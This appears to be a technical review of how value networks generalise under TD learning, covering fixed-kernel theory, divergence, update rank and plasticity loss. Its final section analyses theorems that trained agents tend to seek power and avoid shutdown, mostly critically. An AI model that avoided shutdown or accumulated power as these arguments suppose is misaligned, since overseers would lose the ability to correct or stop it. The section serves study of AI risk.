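Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the values at each state, so that $K = JJ^\top$, and let $\delta$ be the vector of TD errors. Ignoring sampling frequencies, the corrected equation is

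$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = J^\top\delta - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\tfrac12\nabla_\theta\|J^\top\delta\|^2 + \gamma J^\top P K\delta\Big],$$

where the first term in the bracket treats the targets as constants. (Lyle and colleagues print the correction with a plus sign, but expanding the updates gives a minus sign, which also matches their description of the first term as a penalty.) The correction is accurate only over short stretches of training.

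The first term in the bracket penalises large gradients. The second accounts for how an update changes the predictions at next states, and Lyle and colleagues interpret it as discouraging harmful interference between nearby states. They argue that early TD errors jump irregularly from state to state because bootstrapping has not yet spread the rewards. In their account, penalising the gradients of these errors tends to reduce how much an update at one state affects others. The network then behaves more like a lookup table, and may continue to do so when the targets become smoother.

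The penalty alone does not quite establish this. Its size can be written with the kernel:

$$\|J^\top\delta\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\delta_i\,K(i,j)\,\delta_j.$$

Lowering $K(i,j)$ reduces the penalty when states $i$ and $j$ have TD errors of the same sign, and raising it reduces the penalty when the signs are opposite. The penalty therefore favours stronger generalisation between neighbouring states whose errors have opposite signs.

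Ordinary feature learning is a more direct explanation that does not depend on the step size. In the example with three input coordinates, fitting rewards of $(1,-1)$ lowered the similarity between the two observed states from 0.50 to 0.02. The network stopped using the coordinate the two states share because that coordinate does not distinguish them. Irregular early targets could similarly lower the similarity between many pairs of states at once.

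An experiment by Lyle and colleagues supports the broader claim that early targets have a lasting effect on the network. They trained networks first on rapidly varying functions and then on a value function, and the networks interpolated poorly between the training states. The finite-step penalty and ordinary feature learning were both present, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Nonlinear training can still be symmetric

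In the three-coordinate example, adding two reward vectors does not add their values, so the map from reward to value is not linear. It is still symmetric, because swapping the rewards of the two observed states swaps their values and leaves the unseen state's value unchanged. A network can also be linear without being symmetric, as in the earlier example with three outcomes and a kernel entry of 0.9.

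Symmetry under a permutation $\Pi$ means that

$$V(\Pi r) \ \text{has the same distribution over random seeds as}\ \Pi\,V(r),$$

where $V(r)$ is the vector of values after training on $r$. The earlier result for one-hot inputs is a special case of a general argument, derived here. Take any training run on $r$ and rename its states according to $\Pi$. If the environment, data collection, architecture, initialisation and optimiser all treat the renamed states as they treated the originals, the renamed run is exactly as likely as the corresponding run on $\Pi r$. The kernel may change in any way during the run, because the renaming applies to the kernel as well.

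The conditions are demanding because renaming the states must correspond to a transformation of the inputs that doesn't change how training behaves. In the example, swapping the first two input coordinates swaps the observed states and leaves the unseen state unchanged, and the diagonal network treats all coordinates alike. Other swaps might require rotating the inputs. Plain gradient descent on a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights behaves the same way when the inputs are rotated, but the Adam optimiser generally does not, because it scales the step for each weight separately.

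Feature learning cannot create a systematic preference between the permuted states if the conditions hold, but it can enlarge the existing asymmetry if they fail. Suppose the data contain one state with observation $(1, 0.9)$ and a reward of 1, and the agent must value two unseen states with observations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The fixed-kernel fit gives them values of 0.55 and 0.50. In the sparse limit their values are 1 and 0, so a 10% difference between the input coordinates determines which unseen state gets a nonzero value. With initial weights of 0.01, the diagonal network gives 0.73 and 0.30. A version that uses cubes of the weights instead of squares gives 0.88 and 0.14 even with larger initial weights of 0.1.

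Feature learning can also reduce an asymmetry caused by unequal initial weights. Suppose that in the three-coordinate example, the trainable weights for the first coordinate start twice as large as the others. In the fixed-kernel limit, the value of the unseen state becomes $(a+4b)/9$, which depends four times as much on the second state's reward as on the first state's. Rewards of $(2,1)$ give a value of 0.67, and rewards of $(1,2)$ give a value of 1. In the limit of small initial weights, the value is 1 in both cases. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the relative sizes of the initial weights have no effect in this limit, provided none is zero.

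Feature learning can also make overlapping observations easier to tell apart. At the start of the three-coordinate example with equal weights, the network learns the average of the two observed rewards three times as fast as the gap between them. A similar imbalance reversed the orbit count in the earlier early-stopping example. By the end of training on $(1,-1)$, the two speeds differ by only 4%. But after training on $(1,1)$, the network learns the average about 20 times as fast as the gap, so it would be slow to respond if the two rewards later became different.

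## How closely do trained value networks follow the fixed-kernel prediction?

A direct test of the fixed-kernel theory would compute a network's kernel before training, build the reward-to-value matrix from it, and compare the result with the values the network learns. Researchers have mostly tested consequences of the theory instead, such as when values diverge and how much networks with different random seeds disagree. The theory predicts these fairly well, but the kernels of ordinary value networks appear to change a lot during training, contrary to its central assumption that they stay fixed.

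### Predicting when the values diverge

In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) used the kernel to predict divergence in offline Q-learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. They trained three-layer networks on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots and mazes. For the analysis, they left out two common safeguards: keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and computing targets from a slowly updated copy of the network.

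Yue and colleagues' test uses the matrix $A = K(X,X) - \gamma K(X',X)$ from the formula for a finite dataset, where each input in $X'$ now pairs a next state with the action the network currently ranks highest. They call the largest eigenvalue of $-A$ the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). It is the growth rate $g$ from the earlier blow-up formula, so the TD errors should grow if SEEM is positive and decay if it is negative.

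Across runs with different discount factors, SEEM was positive in every run whose values eventually passed a million and in none of the others. Within a single run, the values stayed stable until SEEM rose sharply.

That prediction did not come from the initial kernel, however. In every environment tested, the kernel changed for a while and then settled, with its entries keeping the same proportions even if they all grew. The highest-ranked actions also settled, usually at the edge of the allowed range. The theorem about SEEM covers only training after that point, and the rewards may already have influenced the kernel by then. The experiments therefore support the equation $d\delta/dt = -A\delta$ with an up-to-date kernel, which is a much weaker claim than that the final values can be predicted from a random initialisation.

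The way the values grew is evidence that the kernel changed during training. With a constant kernel, the growth would be exponential, but Yue and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent, the TD errors of a two-layer network grow like $1/(1-ct)$, which reaches infinity in finite time.

A short calculation, derived here, shows why. If all the weights of an $L$-layer ReLU network without biases grow by a factor $s$, its output grows by $s^L$ and its kernel by $s^{2L-2}$. With two layers, both grow by $s^2$. The growth rate is then proportional to the size $u$ of the values, so

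$$\frac{du}{dt} = a u^2, \qquad \frac{1}{u} = \frac{1}{u_0} - at.$$

Yue and colleagues fitted a straight line to $1/u$, the inverse of the error, between steps 450 and 500 of one run. The line reached zero at step 605, which is when the network broke down. At step 590, the fitted line implies errors of nearly 50, whereas exponential growth through the same values at steps 450 and 500 would give only about 14 (calculated here). With the Adam optimiser, which limits how far each weight moves per step, the theory predicts growth proportional to $t^L$ for a network with $L$ layers. Growth in the three-layer networks was roughly cubic in time.

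Yue and colleagues attribute the divergence to how ordinary ReLU networks generalise far from the data. In a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units, an update to the prediction at $(0.1, 0.2)$ changed the prediction at $(4, 4)$ about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, the effect was largest at the updated point and shrank with distance.

On a simulated walking task, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the values stable, while dropout and weight decay made little difference. Practitioners usually use weak weight decay, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that a large enough penalty stops a blow-up.

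Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. This fits the theory, because with less data, bootstrapping relies more often on states and actions outside the dataset. Conservative Q-learning is designed to lower the values of unfamiliar actions. When it was trained on only 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, layer normalisation raised its total score from 50 to 300. With all the transitions, layer normalisation barely changed the scores of the algorithms tested.

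Yue and colleagues say that their analysis does not extend to agents that collect their own data, because new transitions disturb the settled kernel. Layer normalisation still helped such agents on two simulated robots, where it allowed an agent without a slowly updated target network to learn as well as the standard agent with one.

### Uncertainty estimates and the kernel solution itself

Zanger and colleagues tested another consequence of the theory. In the infinite-width limit, the spread of trained values across random seeds does not depend on the rewards. Their method, universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), therefore estimates the spread by training on made-up rewards.

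UVU starts with a fixed random network $g$. For a transition from input $x$ to input $x'$, it defines the artificial reward $g(x) - \gamma g(x')$, which makes $g$ the exact value function. A second network then learns from these rewards by TD. It recovers $g$ where the data determine the values but not elsewhere, and the squared difference between the two networks is the uncertainty estimate. At infinite width, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of ordinary value networks over random seeds.

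In the grid worlds with coloured doors described earlier, agents used such estimates to decide which tasks to reject. Zanger and colleagues compared UVU with ensembles, which measure the disagreement between several separately initialised value functions. The average returns were:

| Largest grid size | UVU | Ensemble of 3 | Ensemble of 15 | Ensemble of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.54 | 8.69 | 10.50 | 10.58 |
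| 8 | 8.03 | 5.91 | 7.68 | 7.92 |
| 9 | 7.29 | 5.04 | 6.69 | 7.03 |
| 10 | 6.72 | 4.64 | 6.09 | 6.53 |

If UVU and the ensemble of 35 estimate the same quantity, they should perform about equally, and they mostly do. Their 90% confidence intervals overlap at size 10 (±0.12 and ±0.16, respectively), but at size 9 the intervals do not overlap and UVU performs better.

The match is only weak evidence that the kernel stays fixed. The returns depend on which tasks an agent rejects, so two methods with different estimates can score alike if they rank the tasks similarly. UVU also has a rationale that doesn't involve a kernel. Two value functions can both have zero TD error and still differ where the data don't determine the values, as Zanger and colleagues illustrate with a table.

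The test of network width is ambiguous in the same way. On the largest grids, UVU's score varied with width much as the scores of the ensembles and plain DQN did. If UVU needed nearly infinite width, it should have fallen behind in narrow networks, but it kept up. This could mean that the theory is accurate at moderate widths, or that UVU doesn't depend on the theory.

St-Arnaud and colleagues replaced the value network in a form of deep Q-learning with their kernel formula. The task was a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door, with extra rewards for these subgoals. They alternated between collecting data and training on mini-batches from a buffer that stayed fixed during training. The loss jumped whenever new data arrived and then quickly fell back to near zero.

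This shows that the formula works as a learning algorithm, at least when the time spent on each batch gradually shrinks and resets with each new round of data. The low loss is expected because an invertible kernel can fit any targets on distinct inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues did not compare the kernel's values with a trained network's on this task, and cite earlier work for such comparisons.

### Update rank in Atari agents

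The clearest sign that kernels change comes from Lyle and colleagues, who measured how an update at one state affects the values of others in trained agents. They sampled $k$ transitions from an agent's replay buffer. For each transition $i$, they took one optimisation step from the current parameters $\theta$, recorded how the value of every sampled state changed, and then undid the step. This gives a matrix with entries

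$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{\theta^{(i)}}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j),$$

where $\theta^{(i)}$ are the parameters after the step on transition $i$. The update rank is the number of singular values of this matrix that exceed a tenth of the largest. In a table, each update changes only one entry, so the rank can be as high as $k$. In a model with a single parameter, all rows are proportional and the rank is 1. A low update rank therefore indicates broad generalisation, and a high one indicates that the network treats states almost separately.

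For small steps of plain gradient descent, $\Delta_{ij}$ is approximately $\eta\,\delta_i K(x_i,x_j)$. Adam and similar optimisers add momentum and give each parameter its own step size. Approximately (derived here),

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \nabla V(x_j)^\top S\,\big[\,m + c\,\delta_i \nabla V(x_i)\,\big],$$

where the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the step sizes, $m$ is the momentum from earlier gradients and $c$ is a constant. The momentum adds the same row to $\Delta$ for every transition. The matrix $S$ gives some parameters more weight than others, so even the remaining part is no longer the ordinary kernel. Lyle and colleagues measured the actual changes for this reason, using the optimiser's current state.

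The networks of DQN agents trained on several Atari games started with a low update rank. The rank rose substantially within about five million frames in games with dense rewards, until the update matrices resembled those of a table. It stayed low in agents that trained without receiving reward. Agents using C51, an algorithm that predicts the distribution of returns, behaved similarly.

If the kernel were fixed, updates would generalise the same way at the end of training as at the start. Training alone does not explain the change in generalisation, since the agents without reward also trained for millions of frames. The rewards probably changed the kernel through the irregular early TD targets discussed in the previous section.

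One weakness of this comparison is that the games also differ in their images, their dynamics and the data the agents collect. Another is that update rank can change when the kernel does not. For three states whose kernel is the identity matrix, plain gradient descent gives an update rank of 3 if the TD errors are 1, 1 and 1, but a rank of 1 if they are 1, 0.05 and 0.05, because two singular values then fall below the threshold (derived here). Rewards that change only the TD errors could therefore produce part of the difference.

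In another experiment, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the targets, Lyle and colleagues trained fresh networks on Atari data to reproduce the outputs of an already trained agent. These networks all started with a much lower update rank than the agent they were copying, and their rank rose as they trained. Networks that learned only the advantages (each action's value minus the average over actions) kept a much lower update rank than networks that learned the full action values. The data came from the same kind of source in each case, so the targets or the training loss must have caused the difference. It is still unclear how much of the difference came from the kernel and how much from the errors.

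Lyle and colleagues also compared TD learning with policy-gradient learning on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. In an algorithm with separate policy and critic networks, the critic had a higher update rank than the policy network in every environment, at least early in training. This comparison controls for the game, but the two ranks are computed from different quantities, changes in value for the critic and changes in action probabilities for the policy.

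The lost generalisation seems to affect how the agents behave. When Lyle and colleagues trained fresh networks to imitate trained Atari agents, the copies changed actions less often than the originals when noise was added to the image. On ProcGen, copies of trained policies did better than the originals on new levels in several games.

### A fixed kernel cannot lose plasticity

A network with a fixed kernel can't lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. If the rewards change after a million steps and the data stay the same, the new errors shrink at the same rates as the old ones, because the matrix $G$ is the same (derived here). So if a network starts to learn more slowly from the same data, either its kernel or its optimiser has changed.

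Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, studied networks that learn a long sequence of tasks and examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at the start of each task. On a sequence of ImageNet classification tasks, an ordinary network's Hessian still had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at task 50, but most had collapsed towards zero by task 300.

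Prakash and colleagues prove that the main part of the Hessian has essentially the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix after weighting by the loss. Error components with small eigenvalues shrink slowly, so whether the network can learn a new task in the available time depends on how much of the initial error lies in the directions with large eigenvalues.

Prakash and colleagues also consider permuted MNIST, where a network classifies handwritten digits and each task shuffles the pixels differently. They prove that the neural tangent kernel at initialisation is the same under every shuffle, so later tasks are no harder for a freshly initialised network. They attribute the trained network's loss of plasticity to a gradual shrinking of the set of directions it can learn quickly. Permuting rewards also leaves the initial kernel unchanged, so a network that learned one reward assignment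 after another might slow down in the same way. Their evidence concerns sequences of tasks, and they report that a regulariser against this shrinking also preserves plasticity in reinforcement learning.

In TD learning, the targets change even if the task doesn't. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* that this causes the kernel matrix to lose rank. A wide network's kernel matrix has full rank with probability 1 at random initialisation, but in reinforcement learning each new fit starts from the solution to the previous one, so this guarantee no longer holds. The matrix could still have full rank without the guarantee, and their main experiments measure gradients and performance rather than the rank of the kernel.

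Those experiments address a second problem, which can occur even with a fixed kernel. After $k$ episodes, the latest episode makes up $1/k$ of the replay buffer, so under uniform sampling it contributes little to the gradient. In the equation with $D$, a newly discovered transition has a small sampling weight, so a fixed-kernel learner would respond slowly to its reward (derived here).

Wu, Tang and colleagues therefore sampled recent transitions more often, which improved their aggregate performance measure by between 13.7% and 30.1% across their experiments. Sampling old transitions more often lowered performance on a simulated humanoid and also made the gradients smaller. Slow learning late in training therefore doesn't by itself show that the kernel has degenerated.

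The size of the targets also matters. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work has linked loss of plasticity to a degenerate kernel. It also reports a 2024 finding by Lyle and others that regression on targets with a large offset causes particularly severe loss of plasticity. Adding a constant to every reward creates such an offset in the values. This shift can change which option leads during training even with a fixed kernel, where it doesn't affect how fast the network can learn, but in an ordinary network it could also reduce the network's ability to respond to later changes in the rewards.

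Making a network wider does not reliably bring it closer to the fixed-kernel regime. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) widened the networks of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained them on 20 Atari games with five seeds each. The wider networks scored worse. When all layers were four times as wide, many units in the dense layers were dormant (almost inactive), but few in the convolutional layers were. Widening only the first dense layer to reach the same number of parameters lowered the scores almost as much.

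A unit that outputs zero on every input adds almost nothing to the kernel, so widespread dormancy suggests that the kernel has changed a lot since initialization. This is consistent with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, which requires a particular scaling of the weights and plain gradient descent. Adam moves each weight by roughly the step size regardless of layer width, so coordinated changes can add up to more in a wider layer. Sokar and Castro recovered the benefits of scale by averaging each convolutional feature over the image before passing it to the dense layers, which greatly reduces the number of weights between the convolutional and dense layers.

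### Freezing or reshaping the features

Researchers can also change the features and observe the effect on learning. An early example is *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* by Ge Yang, Anurag Ajay and Pulkit Agrawal (2022). According to Lyle and colleagues, the paper showed that neural networks' preference for smooth functions can make value estimates less accurate, and proposed using learnable Fourier features with a tuned scale as input to the network.

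Fourier features are sine and cosine waves of the input. If their frequencies come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $b$ and stay fixed, a linear model on many such features has, up to a constant factor, the kernel

$$K(x,x') = e^{-b^2\|x-x'\|^2/2}.$$

For two states at distance 1, the kernel entry is 0.61 when $b=1$ and 0.01 when $b=3$. A larger scale therefore helps the model fit sharp changes in value but reduces generalisation. Yang and colleagues used learnable features, so their networks did not have a fixed kernel. Their argument also applies to fixed kernels, though, because a kernel that is too smooth can leave a value function poorly fitted when training stops.

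Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, froze part of the network instead. He trained agents with PPO on four Atari games. In one condition, the convolutional layers that process the image kept their random initial weights, and only the later dense layers learned. In the other, all layers learned. He then counted how many of the 64 units in the first dense layer had an average activity above a small threshold:

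| Game | Active units, frozen convolutions | Active units, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |
| Breakout | 17–25 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

The Pong figures come from agents that trained with gradually increasing randomness in their controls. Out of a maximum score of 21, three agents with frozen convolutions scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7, and three fully trained agents scored 14.4, 20.5 and 20.6. When Norton switched off the active units, every agent fell to the lowest possible score of −21.

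An agent can therefore play Pong well without learning any convolutional features. But even with the convolutional layers frozen, the kernel was far from fixed. With symmetric random weights and no biases, about half of the 64 hidden units should respond to any given frame at the start, but only 5 to 11 were active after training. The number stayed between 3 and 14 across networks with 32, 64 and 128 units in this layer. Lazy training would instead spread small changes over all the units. Freezing every layer except the last would give a fixed kernel, as in repeating the head-only update that Li and colleagues analyse.

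Norton also followed three of the Pong agents through training. The set of active units stopped changing after 15 to 30 million steps, and the score turned positive 35 to 105 million steps later. This order resembles how the kernel settled in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and the earlier "silent alignment" effect, in which the kernel takes its final shape before the network fits its targets. If early training fixes the representation, the rewards an agent receives then could have a lasting influence. But Norton measured the units' activity, not the kernel, and did not change the rewards.

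### The missing experiment with permuted rewards

No published experiment appears to permute rewards over the same observations and compare lazy networks with networks that learn features. The nearest match is *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which randomised rewards to find out how much agents memorise. It divided the state space into equal bins and multiplied the reward in some or all of them by random numbers between −1 and 1. Each training seed determined both the multipliers and the agent's starting state.

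On a simulated throwing task, agents easily memorised the random rewards when they trained on one seed. With 100 seeds, they mostly learned the original reward, because it was the only part the seeds had in common. In a related experiment, performance collapsed once the randomisation covered every bin.

The trained policies therefore responded to arbitrary changes in the rewards, at least when there was little else to learn. But random multipliers change the reward numbers as well as their locations, so the results are weak evidence about an orbit. The agents also collected their own data, so their training observations could change with the rewards. The experiment did not vary the amount of feature learning in the networks.

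A cleaner test would use one recorded dataset and a fixed policy to evaluate. Starting each time from the same initial weights, an experimenter would train a network on rewards $r_1$, on rewards $r_2$, on their sum and on zero rewards. If the kernel stays fixed, the trained values $f$ must satisfy

$$f(r_1 + r_2) = f(r_1) + f(r_2) - f(0)$$

at every state and every moment of training (derived here from the affine map). The same runs could use permuted copies of one reward vector, and the experimenter could compare the kernels directly at the end. Repeating everything with different output multipliers $\alpha$ would move the network from feature learning to lazy training without changing the architecture, as in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues.

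Measurements are informative only before convergence or at states outside the data, like the unseen state in the three-coordinate example. After convergence, a network reaches the exact values at states in the data whether or not its kernel moved, so the equation holds in either case.

Such an experiment would also settle whether reward caused the differences in update rank that Lyle and colleagues found between Atari games with and without reward. The Atari results leave this open because the games also differed in other ways. With one dataset and several reward assignments, any systematic difference between the final kernels would have to come from the rewards. Reading off the greedy policy for each assignment would then show whether the change in the kernel ever alters what the agent does.

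## What does the analysis imply for theorems about power-seeking?

An experiment with permuted rewards would also test part of an argument about AI risk. The argument is that staying switched on and keeping options open help with most goals, so capable trained agents will tend to do both, possibly against their designers' wishes. This argument works only if permuting the rewards redirects training in a particular way. The fixed-kernel results show some conditions under which it does and some under which it doesn't.

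### The argument and its unproved steps

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite Markov decision process. As Thorstad presents their model, the power of a state $s$ is an average over possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[V^*_r(s) - r(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_r(s)$ is the highest value the agent can achieve from $s$ under rewards $r$. Subtracting $r(s)$ excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

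In one of their environments, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two states, and the agent can move between them. It can stay in either state of the right room, but in only one state of the left room. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the power is 0.50 for shutdown, 0.58 for the left room and 0.67 for the right room (calculated here).

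Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this ranking. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures available after the first include a relabelled copy of those available after the second. The first action is then optimal for at least as many reward vectors in every orbit. Shutdown allows only one future, so it is usually not optimal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaced optimality with retargetability, which made it possible to apply the argument to training. The whole argument then has five steps:

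| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent that keeps its options open can reach more outcomes | Proved for finite environments with suitable symmetries |
| A retargetable process leads to the larger set of outcomes for most permutations of any reward vector | Proved |
| Reinforcement learning is retargetable in this way | Proved for a simple learner with five actions, argued less formally for Montezuma's Revenge |
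| Better algorithms are more retargetable | Speculation |
| Capable agents in the real world will therefore tend to take power from people | Speculation |

Turner and Tadepalli support the fourth step by arguing that an algorithm is more useful if it can train agents for many tasks, not just cleaning rooms. Training for many tasks means that changing the reward changes the outcome. If a designer rewards only the starting position in Montezuma's Revenge, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If the designer moves that reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores very well will learn to get there. On this view, resisting shutdown would have served the goals of the agents of 2022, but they couldn't learn such long sequences of actions, so they didn't resist.

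The progress in exploration described earlier supports this, but only for finding rewards. Better algorithms are not always more retargetable. An algorithm can also improve by generalising from less data, and stronger generalisation between similar states can make a learner slower to respond when a reward singles out one of them.

The last step, from seeking power to harming others, requires more than a preference for keeping options open. In 2021, Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies with $\gamma$ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that power, as they define it, only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include benefiting humanity.

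In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. A group of friends is ordering pizza, and they all want the same toppings but would go along with any suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions open.

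### Testing the step about training

The fixed-kernel results support the third step when training covers every state and converges with an invertible kernel. The kernel then cancels, so the count over an orbit is the same as it would be for exact values.

For a fixed policy, this is still not quite enough for the argument, because an agent that expects to act at random later may prefer the smaller set of outcomes, as in the earlier door example. Q-learning avoids this problem if it keeps sampling every state-action pair and converges, because it then produces an optimal policy and the 2021 theorem applies directly.

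Early stopping can reverse which action most orderings favour. Suppose outcome 1 in the earlier three-outcome example is shutdown, and the two look-alike outcomes are available if the agent stays on. The partly trained network then shuts down in most orderings, although exact values favour staying on. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes the same network stay on in every ordering. Generalisation can therefore also push an agent towards keeping its options open more strongly than exact values would.

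States outside the data are a bigger problem, because permuting their rewards has no effect on training. Suppose an agent can shut down or enter one of nine other states, and the training data contain none of these ten states. If their kernel entries with the training data are all zero, training doesn't change their randomly initialized values. When these values are independent and have equal variance, shutdown has the highest value for 10% of random seeds. When the other nine states look alike and their values have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, that rises to about 37%. (These figures and those in the next paragraph are derived here.) The chance that shutdown has the highest value therefore depends on how similar the other options are, as well as on how many there are.

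Similarity to the training data can matter even more. Suppose the new shutdown state resembles a trained state with a high reward, so that its value averages 0.8 over seeds, while the other nine states average 0. With independent random offsets of standard deviation 0.3, shutdown has the highest value for about 84% of seeds. If the nine alternatives average 0.8 and shutdown averages 0, with the same offsets, shutdown has the highest value for fewer than one seed in a thousand.

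The analysis is consistent with the theorem, which covers only retargetable processes. If permuting the rewards doesn't redirect training, the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent could still be unsafe. A network that avoids shutdown because of its kernel and training data will keep doing so however the designer rearranges the rewards of the unseen states, so it would be harder to correct than a network that responds to those changes.

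### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to extend the argument to new situations. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward vector that may differ from the one the designer used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward vector for which the agent's actions during training are optimal.

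They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Now place the agent in a new state from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down and earns a final reward $r_{\text{term}}$. Other actions lead to a state with reward $r_{\text{rec}}$, which the agent can visit again and again. Let $N$ be the expected discounted number of those visits. If shutdown is optimal, then

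$$r_{\text{term}} \ge N\,r_{\text{rec}}.$$

If shutdown is optimal and $N$ is greater than 1, then $r_{\text{term}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{rec}}$, because all rewards are nonnegative (leaving aside the case where both are zero). Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth $r_{\text{rec}}$ and the repeated visits worth $N\,r_{\text{term}}$, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The agent saw neither state in training, so the swapped reward vector is still compatible with its training. If there are $n$ such recurrent states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

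The discount factor affects how many states have $N > 1$. A state where the agent can stay indefinitely meets this condition if the agent can reach it within 22 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$, or within 459 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$ (calculated here).

Krakovna and Kramar turn this share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random, a simplification they say future work should relax. With nine alternatives, their formula gives shutdown a chance of at most 10%. The fixed-kernel calculation above gives the same figure for a network whose ten unseen states have nothing in common with each other or with the training data, whereas most networks are useful because their inputs do have things in common.

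*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar criticism without the mathematics. Thorstad argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He accepts that developers might give agents too little experience with shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem doesn't show this.

Turner himself criticised the assumption in a written exchange with Krakovna, citing an experiment on a maze-solving network. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Most reward vectors compatible with that training would not make an agent seek cheese or head for the top right in other mazes. The trained network tended to do both, as Turner had predicted from what training had reinforced. This result would have been very unlikely if the network's goal had been chosen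 at random from those compatible with training.

Krakovna agreed that the compatible set can't predict how a particular network will generalise, but said it only needs to predict a tendency to seek power. She added that the tendencies Turner described could count as compatible goals in a broader sense. Another participant pointed out that an agent's behaviour can be optimal for some reward function even if the network contains no representation of that function. Turner replied that almost any behaviour fits some reward function after the fact, so the existence of such a function doesn't help predict the behaviour. He accepted that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions, but not that the assumptions are likely to hold.

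Turner's objection undermines the figure of $n/(n+1)$, because that figure comes from giving all compatible goals equal weight. The objection doesn't rule out that an agent that wants cheese would avoid being switched off before reaching it. Turner still expects agents with goals to seek power in many situations, but he doesn't think these theorems are a good reason to expect it.

### What a count over permutations can predict

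Even a correct count describes a set of reward vectors, and a designer uses only one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the theorems as results about tendencies across possible goals, not about any fixed agent. Suppose a game lasts up to a million steps, the agent can stop at any of them, and each possible reward function rewards stopping at one particular step. Most of these functions make it optimal to keep going at step 436, but a designer who wants the agent to stop there can choose the one that rewards it.

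Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values creates a counterpart who prefers robbery. If blackmail and murder are also options, many more permutations favour a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one. Thorstad concludes that counting permutations is informative only if training could easily have produced the permuted values.

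Tarsney offers a partial defence, treating permutation symmetry as a way to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. If we know nothing about them, any assignment of utilities to outcomes should be as likely as its permutations. He also assumes that no utility function is ruled out and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Under these assumptions, if one option makes available everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

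Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict them all. With four outcomes, suppose an agent can choose between two kinds of power:

- Excluding one outcome gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3.
- Favouring one outcome gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.

If three outcomes have utility 1 and one has utility 0, excluding the bad outcome is worth 1 and favouring a good one is worth 5/6. If only one outcome has utility 1, excluding a bad outcome is worth 1/3 and favouring the good one is worth 1/2. Excluding is therefore better under every permutation of the first set of utilities, and favouring is better under every permutation of the second. So we can't predict which the agent will choose just from knowing that all permutations are equally likely. Tarsney finds power-seeking easier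 to predict when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, and he doesn't claim that real agents' goals are random.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. He argues that either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

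For a learner, the answer depends on its rewards, data and kernel. If the Dreamland states have different rewards, and training covers all of them and converges, the learner responds to every difference and the count holds. If the states are unseen in training and look alike, they behave more like a single state, as the nine similar alternatives did in the calculation above.

A similar choice arises in Montezuma's Revenge over which rewards to permute. The earlier three-to-one majority for leaving the first room comes from permuting the rewards for items. When Turner and Tadepalli instead permute the rewards for every possible final screen, the majority is far larger, roughly the number of screens outside the room divided by the number inside. Designers are more likely to reward items than to give each screen an unrelated reward, so the smaller majority seems more relevant in practice.

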